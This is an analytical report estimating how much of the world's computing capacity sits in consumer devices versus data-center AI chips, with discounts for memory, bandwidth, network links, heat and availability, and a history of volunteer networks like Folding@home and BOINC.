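| | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics cards | 37 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Current consoles | 17 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
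| PCs without a gaming card | 18 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Phones and tablets | 45 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Consumer total, middle | 117 | 30.1 | 35.1 |
| Consumer total, low to high | 49 to 218 | 11.7 to 65.9 | 13.5 to 75.8 |
| Data-center AI chips sold by end of 2025 | about 20 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Consumer share, middle | 85% | 60% | 64% |
| Consumer share, low to high | 71 to 92% | 37 to 77% | 40 to 79% |

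The 16-bit and 8-bit shares are close because most chips, like the H100, run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Gaming cards account for the whole difference. Their 16-bit figure assumes 32-bit running totals, as in training, while their 8-bit figure uses the faster integer rate. Using the slower 8-bit rate would cut the cards' contribution to 5 million H100e and the consumer share to 60 percent, the same as at 16 bits.

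The 32-bit column needs more caution because Epoch AI's H100e is an 8-bit measure, and a chip that equals 2.5 H100s at 8 bits may not equal 2.5 at 32 bits. The column therefore assumes that each of the about 20 million chips performs 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, as an H100 does. This probably overstates data-center capacity, because the total includes more than 2 million of the small TPU v5e chips. A lower figure would raise the consumer share further above 85 percent.

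But the 32-bit share is a poor measure of capacity for AI work, because it ignores the units that do most of the arithmetic in an accelerator. Counted at the Tensor Cores' TF32 rate of about 495 trillion operations per second, 20 million H100e would outperform all the consumer devices in the middle estimate, and the consumer share would drop from 85 to 44 percent. Counting ordinary 32-bit operations supports the argument that consumers still own most computing capacity, but few AI developers would choose to use those operations.

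The consumer share also depends on whether the data-center total includes chips awaiting installation. Counting only the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025 raises the consumer share at 8 bits to 69 percent, and counting 12 million raises it to 75 percent. The figure for running chips is arguably the better match, since the consumer total counts devices that people already own and use. The sales total is still more useful for tracking change, because the length of the installation delay is a guess.

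### How much depends on phone NPUs

Phones and tablets account for 58 percent of the consumer total at 8 bits and two thirds at 16 bits, and nearly all of their contribution comes from the assumption about NPUs. With 5 billion devices in use, changing the average per device by 1 trillion 8-bit operations per second changes the total by 2.5 million H100e, which is more than OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

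The table below shows the middle estimate with phones counted in different ways. The versions that leave out NPUs count the phones' graphics processors and assume that they run twice as fast at 16 bits and four times as fast at 8 bits as they do at 32 bits, the same ratios as the Xbox Series X.

| What the consumer total includes | Share at 16 bits | Share at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with phone NPUs | 60% | 64% |
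| Everything, with phones' graphics processors in place of NPUs | 44% | 51% |
| No phones or tablets | 33% | 43% |
| Gaming graphics cards only | 20% | 34% |

Leaving out phone NPUs reduces consumer hardware's share of computing capacity from a clear majority to about half at 8 bits and to a minority at 16 bits. It makes no difference at 32 bits.

Many NPU ratings are given without a precision, which is another source of error. If the average of 8 trillion assumed here is a 4-bit figure, the 8-bit rate would be about half that, and the consumer share would fall to 56 percent. However, the average will rise as newer phones such as the iPhone 18 Pro replace older ones.

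NPUs run trained models, so they belong in a total that measures how much inference with small models the world's devices could do. The row for gaming cards is more relevant to training. At 16 bits, all the gaming cards in the middle estimate match about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. This comparison is before any discount for memory, connections or the hours when owners are using their cards.

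### The change from 2023 to 2026

Three years earlier, the consumer share was close to 100 percent by any of these measures. Epoch AI's figures from the start of 2022 through March 2023 add up to 0.4 million H100e. At the H100's ordinary 32-bit rate, that is 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 0.7 percent of AI Impacts' central estimate of 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 32 bits for all GPUs in the world at about that time.

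The rows leave out many chips that were then in use, because they contain no Nvidia sales before 2022, no Google sales before late 2022 and nothing from other designers before 2024. Epoch AI's *Nvidia chip production* reports that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If that held in 2022, chips sold before that year made up about 43 percent of the stock at the end of it, and including them would add roughly 0.2 million H100e. Older Google and Amazon chips would add more, but a total of 1 million is probably a generous allowance. Even with 1 million H100e and AI Impacts' low estimate for the world, data centers would have held less than 5 percent of global computing capacity at 32 bits.

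The middle estimate is compatible with AI Impacts' figure, which comes from a very different method. The middle estimate for consumer devices is 7.9 × 10^21 operations per second at 32 bits at the end of 2025, about twice AI Impacts' figure for all GPUs in early 2023. The difference implies growth of 28 percent a year, slightly above the 21 to 27 percent that the older estimates imply for 2007 to 2023. However, AI Impacts' range is wide enough to fit many other values.

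For consumer devices to keep their share of 8-bit capacity, their capacity would have had to grow as fast as that of AI chips. Epoch AI's total rose from 0.4 million H100e in March 2023 to 20 million at the end of 2025, a 50-fold increase, or slightly more than a quadrupling every year. With the higher starting figure of 1 million, the increase is 20-fold, or nearly a tripling every year. To match even the 20-fold increase, AI Impacts' 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s would have had to reach 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s by the end of 2025. That is the 32-bit capacity of about 760 million RTX 5090s, and more than five times the high estimate for all consumer devices.

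Some of the growth in H100e comes from chips that are faster only at low precision. The number of chips, which isn't affected by this, rose from about 1.2 million in Epoch AI's data through March 2023 to 20 million by the end of 2025. Consumer capacity would still have had to grow almost threefold a year to keep up, and sales and replacement of phones, PCs and consoles don't add capacity at anything close to that rate.

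The next table shows the change at 8 bits, assuming the middle consumer total grew 30 percent a year. Totals are in millions of H100e.

| Date | Data-center AI chips sold | Consumer devices | Consumer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.4 | 17 | 98% |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | 21 | 93% |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | 27 | 80% |
| Mid-2025 | 12.6 | 31 | 71% |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 35 | 64% |
| Mid-2026 | 33 | 40 | 55% |

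The consumer growth rate hardly affects the early part of the table. If consumer capacity had grown 50 percent a year, the total for March 2023 would be 11.5 million H100e and the consumer share would still exceed 90 percent.

Companies added 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025. At 2.5 times that rate, they would have added nearly 10 million in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the data-center total to about 43 million, the same as the consumer total. Epoch AI has already published figures for part of this increase, reporting that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, reaching 2 million H100e.

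The date when data centers overtake consumer devices depends on the estimate of consumer capacity, which is very uncertain. With the low consumer values, data centers overtook consumer devices in the second quarter of 2025. With the middle values but without phone NPUs, they overtook them around the start of 2026. With the high values, they would not catch up until late 2027, even if their growth continued at the recent rate. Counting only installed chips would delay each date by a quarter or two. At ordinary 32-bit precision, consumer devices are still far ahead.

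Different assumptions therefore move the crossover by about two and a half years. That is short compared with the decades in which nearly all computing capacity was outside data centers, so the direction of the change is much more certain than the current share. Doubling the middle estimate of the consumer total would delay the crossover by only a little more than a year, because the data-center stock grows about 2.6-fold annually.

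### DeLong's guess

DeLong's estimate of the world's computing capacity is much lower. In his 2026 post, he guesses that all the world's computers can perform 10^10 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the same unit he uses for his own Mac. He guesses that about 4 percent of this capacity, or 4 × 10^8 trillion operations per second, is in intensive use in supercomputers, busy cloud servers and company data centers. He does not show a calculation for either figure.

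Both figures are far too low. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 come to about 4 × 10^10 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so AI chips alone had four times the capacity DeLong estimates for the whole world. Chips awaiting installation do not explain the gap, because the more cautious assumption of 12 million H100e still gives more than twice his world total. Adding the middle estimate for consumer devices brings the total to 1.1 × 10^11 trillion, eleven times his figure.

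His figure for computers in intensive use is off by a larger factor. It equals about 200,000 H100e, a level that Epoch AI's estimate of cumulative sales passed in late 2022. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center by capacity, now holds almost 1.5 million H100e, about seven times as much, according to Epoch AI.

Some of the error may come from DeLong's historical figures. He cites Hilbert and López for a world total of 10^5 trillion operations per second in 2006. Their inventory gives nearly 2 × 10^8 trillion instructions per second (196 exa-IPS) for 2007, about 2,000 times as much, which one year of growth cannot explain. He also quotes 25 to 30 exaFLOP/s of 64-bit arithmetic for public clouds and supercomputers in 2023. AI chips are many times faster at 8 bits, so a guess based on the 64-bit figure without conversion would be much too low.

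The error affects DeLong's conclusion that people could do 20 times as much useful computing as they do now if they could put all the world's computers to work. That would require the idle machines to have far more capacity than the busy ones. In the middle estimate, consumer devices had about 1.8 times the nominal 8-bit capacity of AI data centers at the end of 2025, and 1.2 times by mid-2026. Running every phone, PC and console at full speed alongside fully used data centers in mid-2026 would therefore have provided little more than twice the capacity of the data centers alone.

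## Measurements of what memory, links and availability leave usable

The estimates above count every chip at its rated speed. A chip reaches that speed only when the model fits in its memory, data arrives fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the device is on, cool and running suitable software. Consumer devices meet these conditions less often than data-center chips. They fall furthest below their rated speed when many home machines train one model together, because a home internet connection is thousands of times slower than the links inside a server.

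### Memory size

Running a model takes memory for its parameters and some working space. Training also requires storing several more numbers per parameter. After each batch of text, the computer calculates a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's errors. An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, stores a running average of each parameter's past gradients and another of their squares.

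*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on spreading training across many GPUs, adds up the bytes for the common mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each. A more precise copy of the parameter takes 4 bytes, and Adam's averages take 4 bytes each. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count:

memory in bytes = 16 × number of parameters

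A card with 24 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, can therefore hold the data structures for training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That leaves no room for activations, the intermediate results that the computer stores while it processes a batch, so the practical limit is lower. *ZeRO* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model of this size. Its parameters take only 3 GB at 16 bits, but standard software could not train it on a 32 GB GPU.

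Training a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, takes 10.7 terabytes of memory before activations. That would fill 448 cards of 24 GB or 135 H100s. Running the same model at 4 bits per parameter takes about 336 GB, which 14 of the 24 GB cards could just hold.

One way developers can get around the limit is to move some of the data to the computer's main memory. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) reports that this lets one GPU train a model ten times larger without losing efficiency. The total is still 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters would take 160 GB. With a 24 GB card, at least 136 GB of that would have to fit in main memory, far more than a typical gaming PC has.

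The other way is to train only a small part of the model. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) did this on an iPhone 17 Pro in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*. Training all 3 billion of the model's parameters would need 48 GB of memory. They stored the model at 4 bits per parameter, froze it, and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They also recalculated most activations when needed instead of storing them. Memory use peaked at 4.1 GB for training examples of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

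The phone has 12 GB of memory, but its operating system shut down the training app when it used more than about 6 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, 6 GB is enough to train a model with 375 million parameters. Adapters avoid this limit because they need gradients and averages only for the weights they add. They can fit an existing model to its owner's habits, but they do not replace the training that produced the model. Even with an adapter, an 8-billion-parameter model could train only on examples of up to 256 tokens, and 0.3 percent of the records in the test were that short.

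### Memory bandwidth and the roofline model

A chip must read numbers from memory before it can multiply them. If a task performs many operations on each byte it reads, the arithmetic units set the speed. If it performs few, the units wait for data. The roofline model expresses this as a formula:

attainable rate = the lower of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The name comes from the graph, which slopes upward while bandwidth is the limit and then runs flat at the peak rate. Dividing the peak rate by the bandwidth gives the number of operations per byte at which the two limits meet. For an H100 at 16 bits, that is 989.5 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte.

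Language models perform very few operations per byte when they write for one user. They produce one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads all the parameters and uses each in one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes, so this is one operation per byte. At that ratio, memory bandwidth limits an H100 to 3.35 trillion operations per second, about a third of one percent of its 16-bit rate. Storing the parameters at 4 bits gives four operations per byte, still far too few to reach the chip's full rate.

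The speed of writing therefore depends almost entirely on bandwidth:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For each token, the chip reads a number of bytes roughly equal to the size of the model. Long conversations add to this because the chip also rereads stored data about earlier tokens. Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the chip doesn't read the rest.

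The table applies both formulas. The last column is the ceiling for a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, which takes up 4 GB.

| Chip | 16-bit rate (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte for full speed | Tokens/s, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro | 17.5 | 77 | 227 | 19 |
| RTX 4090 | 165.2 | 1,008 | 164 | 252 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 3,350 | 295 | 838 |

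Measured speeds are lower. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on four devices. An iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40.5 tokens per second, reading about 30 GB of parameters per second. That is 40 percent of the iPhone 17 Pro's listed bandwidth and probably a larger share of the 16 Pro's.

The same tests included the Hailo-10H, an accelerator for small computers rated at 40 trillion operations per second. It generated 6.9 tokens per second, which takes about 21 billion operations per second, or 0.05 percent of the rating. The manufacturer reports 6.82 tokens per second for the same language model, so the test setup does not explain the low speed. The combined ratings of such chips are therefore a poor guide to how fast they generate text.

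Processing a prompt is faster than generating text because the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once, using each parameter many times per read from memory. The iPhone 16 Pro processed prompts at an average of 607 tokens per second but generated text at 26.

Data centers get a similar benefit from batching, in which a chip answers many requests together and uses each parameter it reads for many answers. At 16 bits, an H100 needs roughly 300 simultaneous requests before its arithmetic units become the limit. The H100's peak arithmetic rate would then allow almost 62,000 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 838 for one user. A gaming card can batch too, but an owner chatting with a model at home sends only one request at a time.

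### Links between chips

When several chips train one model, they must combine their results. In data parallelism, each node calculates gradients on its own data, and all nodes then average them. The standard method, all-reduce, requires each of N nodes to send 2 × (N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, according to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*. A model with 1 billion parameters has 2 GB of gradients at 16 bits, so with many nodes, each sends about 4 GB per update.

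The time this takes depends on the link. Nvidia lists 900 GB per second for NVLink, which connects H100s in one server, and 128 GB per second for fifth-generation PCI Express (PCIe), the standard slot for expansion cards. Both figures combine the two directions, so the table halves them for comparison with a home upload. The home upload speed of 60 megabits per second is an assumption.

| Link | GB/s each way | Multiple of home upload | Time to send 4 GB |
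|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink between H100s | 450 | 60,000 | 9 milliseconds |
| PCIe generation 5 (H100, RTX 5090) | 64 | 8,500 | 63 milliseconds |
| PCIe generation 4 (RTX 4090) | 32 | 4,300 | 125 milliseconds |
| Single PCIe lane on a Raspberry Pi 5 | 0.5 | 67 | 8 seconds |
| Home upload | 0.0075 | 1 | 9 minutes |

Tummalapalli and colleagues tested the Hailo chip on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. The Pi's slot is much slower than a gaming PC's, but still 67 times as fast as the home upload. NVLink would still be 6,000 times as fast as a fiber connection with ten times that upload speed.

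The damage depends on how much work a node does between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and an exchange sends about four bytes per parameter. The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves:

computing time ÷ sending time = 1.5 × tokens per exchange × upload speed ÷ computing rate

The upload speed is in bytes per second and the computing rate in operations per second. Suppose an RTX 4090 achieves 40 percent of its 16-bit rate and processes 32,768 tokens between exchanges. It computes for three seconds and then sends data for nine minutes, so it spends about 0.6 percent of its time computing. To raise that to half, it would have to process 5.9 million tokens between exchanges. A thousand such cards would then process 5.9 billion tokens per model update, but developers normally use tens of millions at most. A later section covers ways to exchange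 less data or exchange it less often.

Models that do not fit on one card create a different kind of traffic. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds different layers and sends intermediate results for every token to the next card. If a large model represents each token as 7,000 numbers of 16 bits, a card sends 14,000 bytes per token, and a home upload link can carry about 540 tokens per second. At that rate, one chain of cards would take around 60 years to process a trillion tokens, not counting the gradients that must travel back.

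Data movement is already a problem for two cards on home links, and it eventually limits data centers as well. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, modeled three-month training runs on data-center hardware. In their model, utilization starts to fall substantially above about 10^28 FLOP, and runs above about 10^31 FLOP are infeasible even at low utilization. Epoch AI's summary of the research, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives higher thresholds of 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP. These limits are theoretical, and processing more data per update would raise them.

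### Product choices that widen the gap

Some differences between gaming cards and data-center chips come from how Nvidia configures and sells its products. Its specifications show this most clearly for gaming and data-center products that share a chip design.

The RTX 3090 gaming card and the A40 data-center card use the same chip, the GA102, and have almost equal ordinary 32-bit rates of 35.6 and 37.4 trillion operations per second. But the RTX 3090 runs matrix arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, at about half the A40's speed. Nvidia rates the RTX 3090 at 71.2 trillion operations per second for this arithmetic when totals are kept in 32 bits, and its paper on the RTX 4090 generation lists 149.7 trillion for the A40.

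The next generation does not show the same split between the RTX 4090 and the L40 data-center card, which also share a chip design. Their bfloat16 rates are 165.2 and 181 trillion operations per second, a gap that matches the L40's larger number of active units. For the RTX 4090 at 8 bits with 32-bit totals, Nvidia's papers conflict. The one from the card's launch gives 660.6 trillion and a later one gives 330.3 trillion. The lower figure is more plausible because it matches the halving that both papers show at 16 bits.

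The A40 and L40 data-center cards have 48 GB of memory, twice as much as the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, the gaming cards with the same chip designs. Training or running a model that needs between 24 and 48 GB therefore takes two gaming cards but only one data-center card.

Connecting the two cards has also become harder. Nvidia's paper on the GA102 chip lists NVLink as a key feature, but Nvidia removed the connector from its next generation of gaming cards, so traffic between them must go through PCIe. As the table above shows, the H100's NVLink is about 14 times as fast as the RTX 4090's PCIe link and seven times as fast as the RTX 5090's.

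Nvidia also uses its software licenses to keep gaming cards out of data centers. Its February 2025 driver license restricts the software for GeForce cards to hardware the user owns and states that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The license does not define a data center. Another Nvidia license for GeForce software contains a similar ban but exempts blockchain processing.

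The ban discourages companies from putting thousands of cheap cards in one building, where they could share much faster links, but it does not directly reduce what a card in a home can do. Both licenses also forbid customers from using the software to provide commercial hosting services, which could matter to owners who want to rent out their cards.

### Heat and batteries

Phones have no fans, so when a phone gets hot, its operating system lowers the clock rate of its processors. A speed measured in the first minute therefore overstates the speed the phone can sustain for hours.

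In the experiment by Geyko and colleagues, the iPhone 17 Pro began training at 166 tokens per second and settled at between 83 and 89. Half of the slowdown came within about six minutes, and the speed was close to its final level after little more than half an hour. It did not recover during runs of up to seven hours.

Geyko and colleagues tried training in bursts and pausing for one or three seconds after each step, but every schedule completed 8 to 22 percent less work per hour than continuous training. This was true even though an idle phone regained 95 percent of its lost speed within six minutes. The phone was already using about as much power as its case could dissipate, roughly 4 watts, and running faster for a short time uses more energy per operation.

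Inference causes the same slowdown. Tummalapalli and colleagues had each device write the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second break between runs. The iPhone 16 Pro's speed fell from a peak of 40.5 tokens per second to 23.7, a loss of 41 percent. The speed of a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, with its screen off and settings chosen to limit heat, fell from 12.2 to about 10.4. They tested only one phone of each model, so the exact percentages may not apply to others.

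A phone can also generate more tokens before reaching its temperature limit if it runs more slowly. In a test reported in *EnerInfer* (2026), an NPU at full speed produced 690 tokens in 40 seconds before the device reached that limit. At a more efficient setting, it lasted 165 seconds and produced 1,784 tokens. The device was already warm at the start, at 37 °C.

Laptops have fans but still face a power limit on battery. Tummalapalli and colleagues measured a steady 132 tokens per second on an RTX 4050 laptop running on battery. Its graphics processor drew 34 watts, below its 75-watt limit. The 20 runs took less than six minutes and used 12 percent of the charge, a rate that would empty the battery in under an hour, although they estimate that such work would drain a typical laptop in two to three hours.

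The phones last longer because they use little power. The iPhone 17 Pro can train for about three and a half hours on a full charge, or 1.3 million tokens. It would need to be on a charger to contribute seriously to a shared project.

### Software

Most AI software for consumer devices is optimized for inference. Geyko and colleagues examined eleven software packages that run or train models. Training requires a chip to multiply by the model's compressed parameters in a different order than inference does, so it needs separate code. Of the ten packages other than Apple's MLX, only one had fast code for this step, added in July 2026. Six could not train on compressed parameters at all, and three first converted the parameters to a larger format.

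MLX contained suitable code, but it was faulty and the program never used it. After Geyko and colleagues repaired it, a complete training run took 1.74 hours instead of 2.55 and used a third less energy. The hardware had not changed, so a software update can close part of the gap between nominal and usable capacity.

The Samsung phone is a more extreme case. It took 91 seconds to process a 258-token prompt, while the iPhone took less than half a second. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute this mainly to their software and its settings, which split the work into small pieces to avoid overheating. The phone processed prompt tokens more slowly than it generated new ones, although its hardware should allow the reverse.

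Software also determines which part of a chip is used. Both iPhone tests used MLX, which runs on the phone's graphics processor and not on its NPU, but the NPU supplies almost all the phone capacity in the 8-bit and 16-bit totals above. Consoles are even harder to use because their manufacturers control the software.

### Availability and electricity

López and Hilbert's correction for hours of use showed that people use their computers for only a small part of the day. Not all of the remaining hours are available, because many machines are off or asleep. The calculations below assume that a gaming card or phone is available for eight hours a day, for example overnight, but no measurement supports this figure.

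iPhones also restrict what apps can do in the background. Geyko and colleagues found that background apps on their phone couldn't use the graphics processor, so training stopped within seconds when the user switched away. The app had to stay open with the screen on. Android places fewer restrictions on background work.

Electricity is a bigger expense for gaming cards than for phones. An RTX 4090 running at its full 450 watts for eight hours a day uses about 1,300 kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost almost $200, not counting the rest of the PC. Running a phone that draws a little over 4 watts for the same hours would cost less than $2.

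Gaming cards also use more energy per operation than data-center chips. At 40 percent utilization, an RTX 4090 performs about 150 billion 16-bit operations per joule and an H100 about 570 billion. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would use 19 gigawatt-hours on the gaming cards and 5 on the H100s, excluding cooling and other equipment. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the gaming cards would cost $2.8 million. A company could afford that, but in a volunteer project the participants would have to pay it.

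Training the adapter took about 0.04 joules per token, and each token required roughly 18 billion operations, so the iPhone performed about 450 billion operations per joule, three times the estimate for the gaming card. The comparison is rough because the phone's figure is measured and excludes charging losses, while the others are based on an assumed utilization.

### A chain of discounts for training

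The next table follows an RTX 4090 and an iPhone 17 Pro from their nominal 8-bit rates to what they could contribute to training one shared model. Rates are in trillions of operations per second, and those that account for availability are averaged over the day.

| Step | RTX 4090 | iPhone 17 Pro | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal 8-bit rate | 660.6 | 35 | card specified by Nvidia; phone from press reports |
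| 16-bit rate for training | 165.2 | 17.5 | card specified, with 32-bit totals; phone half the 8-bit rate |
| Rate in actual training, device cool | 66.1 (× 0.4) | 3.0 (× 0.17) | card assumed; phone calculated from measured speed |
| Rate after hours of work | 66.1 (× 1) | 1.55 (× 0.52) | card assumed; phone measured |
| Available eight hours a day | 22.0 (× 1/3) | 0.52 (× 1/3) | both assumed |
| Exchange after every 32,768 tokens | 0.12 (× 0.006) | 0.10 (× 0.19) | calculated from an assumed home upload |

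The phone's actual training rate comes from the adapter experiment, where it processed 166 tokens per second on a 3-billion-parameter model. At about six operations per parameter for each token, that is about 3 trillion operations per second. The rate is low partly because the software used the graphics processor, while the 17.5 trillion in the row above is for the NPU.

In the last row, the card and the phone contribute almost the same amount, although the card computes more than 40 times as fast. When the home upload is the bottleneck, a faster chip spends more time idle. The similarity is only theoretical for large models, because the phone cannot hold the training data for more than about 375 million parameters.

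Both devices would contribute far more with less frequent exchanges. If each processed 5.9 million tokens between exchanges, the card would contribute 11 trillion operations per second and the phone 0.51 trillion. An H100 running around the clock at 40 percent utilization performs 396 trillion, so matching it would take 36 of the cards, compared with more than 3,000 if they exchanged after every 32,768 tokens.

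The RTX 4090 is also about eight times as fast as the average gaming card assumed in the previous section. If every owner made their card available for eight hours a day, the combined 16-bit capacity of those gaming cards would fall from the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s to 1.7 million, before any loss on the links.

### A chain of discounts for inference

For inference, tokens per second are a more useful measure. The table is for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, quantized to 4 bits and generating text for one user. The phone is an iPhone 16 Pro, for which sustained measurements exist.

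| Step | RTX 4090 | iPhone 16 Pro | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed if only nominal 8-bit operations mattered | 220,000 | 11,700 | calculated from ratings |
| Ceiling set by memory bandwidth | 1,344 | about 100 | card specified; phone uses the iPhone 17 Pro's bandwidth |
| Speed with real software, device cool | 672 (× 0.5) | 40.5 | card assumed; phone measured |
| Speed after repeated use | 672 (× 1) | 23.7 (× 0.59) | card assumed; phone measured |
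| Average over the day at eight hours | 224 (× 1/3) | 7.9 (× 1/3) | both assumed |

Memory bandwidth causes by far the largest drop. The home internet connection is not listed because a model that fits on one device exchanges at most the user's text with other machines. The last row matters only for pooling the devices. An owner who wants an immediate answer gets the speed in the row above it.

### Why the discount depends on the task

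The discount for consumer hardware also depends on how much capacity the data-center chip loses in the same task. In the inference table, the RTX 4090 loses more than 99 percent of its nominal capacity to memory bandwidth, but so does an H100 generating text for one user. The RTX 4090's capacity relative to the H100 therefore barely changes, from 0.33 by nominal 8-bit operations to 0.30 by memory bandwidth. On the same two measures, the iPhone 17 Pro rises from 1/57 of an H100 to 1/44. The RTX 4090's relative output falls sharply if the H100 processes hundreds of requests together while the RTX 4090 serves only its owner.

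The same applies to training. An owner who trains an adapter on private data doesn't exchange data with other machines, so the link causes no loss, and the main losses come from memory, heat and software. When machines train a new model jointly, the link adds a loss that depends on how often they exchange updates. A single card or phone contributes nothing to a model too large for its memory unless several machines divide the model between them.

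## Observed networks that pooled consumer machines

Volunteer science projects have attracted well under one percent of the world's consumer machines, even during the surge of early 2020. Ethereum mining, which paid owners for their cards' work, used roughly 23 million graphics cards at its peak, or about 9 percent of the gaming cards in use. In both cases, each machine could finish its work without waiting for any other.

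### How the machines receive work

Folding@home, which began in 2000, simulates how proteins move. Simulating the folding of even a small protein could once have taken a single computer thousands of years, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021). The project's researchers therefore divided the problem into short simulations, called work units, that run independently. A volunteer's computer downloads a work unit, runs it without contacting the project's servers, and returns the result tens of minutes to a few days later.

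BOINC, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, lets any research group distribute work in a similar way. It came from the team behind SETI@home, which searched radio telescope data for signals from other civilizations. Its founder describes it in Anderson (2019), *BOINC*. BOINC runs jobs at the lowest priority so they do not slow down the owner's programs. On phones, it works only when the device is plugged in, fully charged and on Wi-Fi.

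Volunteers' machines can return wrong results because of hardware faults or cheating. BOINC's standard check is to send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result if their answers match. This halves the useful capacity, so projects can check machines with a good record less often.

Anderson cites studies suggesting that desktop computers are available for such work about 60 percent of the time and mobile devices about 40 percent. Both figures are higher than the eight hours a day, or a third of the day, assumed in the previous section. However, people who join such projects may be more likely than others to leave their machines on.

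### Folding@home in 2020 and after

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Folding@home began studying the virus's proteins. In less than three months, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that people joined because they wanted to do something when they felt helpless.

Official statistics that a volunteer copied into *F@H OS Stats*, a thread on the Folding@home forum, show the project's total rising from 99 petaFLOPS (1 petaFLOPS = 10^15 FLOP/s) before the surge to 958 petaFLOPS during it. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reported 1.5 exaFLOPS, or 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, on March 26. By April 13 the project was claiming about 2.4 exaFLOPS, in an announcement quoted in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). The usual figure for the peak is 2.43 exaFLOPS, about 25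 times the total before the surge.

The researchers struggled to keep all these machines busy. TechPowerUp's *Folding@Home Surpasses 2.4 Exaflops* (2020) reported that they were scrambling to create more simulations.

Most of the new capacity soon disappeared. *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing in the Context of Biological Simulation* (Hofmann, 2021) gives 0.22 exaFLOPS for about February 2021, roughly 90 percent less than ten months earlier. The project's statistics for October 31, 2025, show 24.8 petaFLOPS, about 1 percent of the peak and a quarter of the pre-pandemic total.

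### What the 2.43 exaFLOPS figure counts

Folding@home publishes two totals, native and x86. Folding@home's *FLOPS* page explains that a graphics processor can calculate an exponential in one native operation, while an ordinary x86 PC processor needs about 20. The x86 total counts all 20 operations for the graphics processor. Such functions are a small part of the work, so the x86 total is only about twice the native one. The 2.43 exaFLOPS figure is an x86 total, equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^18 native FLOP/s, which matches the ordinary 32-bit arithmetic of about 18,000 H100s.

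The project calculates both totals by counting devices and multiplying by a fixed rate for each type, rather than by measuring completed operations. It uses 3.53 trillion x86 operations per second for a graphics processor and 0.0127 trillion for a processor core. These rates are low. Zimmerman and colleagues note that the GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, can run at about three times the graphics processor rate.

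The website's device count, however, overstates the number of active machines because it includes every machine that has returned work in the past 50 days, even if its owner has since quit. Zimmerman and colleagues instead used a three-day window in their paper and found a peak of 1.01 exaFLOPS, from about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million processor cores.

Because the rates are fixed, a published total also implies a number of graphics processors. The April 2020 peak implies about 670,000, compared with about 27,000 before the surge. If the project still uses the same rates, the October 2025 totals imply only about 6,400.

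Nearly all of the capacity came from graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* attributed the 1.5 exaFLOPS of late March to 4.6 million processor cores and listed 435,563 graphics processors as an addition, but at the project's own rates, the cores supplied less than 4 percent of the total.

### SETI@home and BOINC

SETI@home ran on about a million computers around 2004 and performed 60 trillion operations per second, according to *HEP@Home*. Two years later, *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* put the sustained rate of a typical project's machines at 95.5 trillion operations per second. *Astrophysics in 2006* (2007) reports that SETI@home had just under 600,000 participants and more than 1.3 million computers in February 2007, although the computer count may include machines that were no longer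 active.

After that, throughput grew because the machines became faster, while their number stayed flat or fell. *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (2010) puts all volunteer computing at more than 7 petaFLOPS in November 2010. According to Anderson, the total had reached 93 petaFLOPS by December 2018, with about 700,000 active devices.

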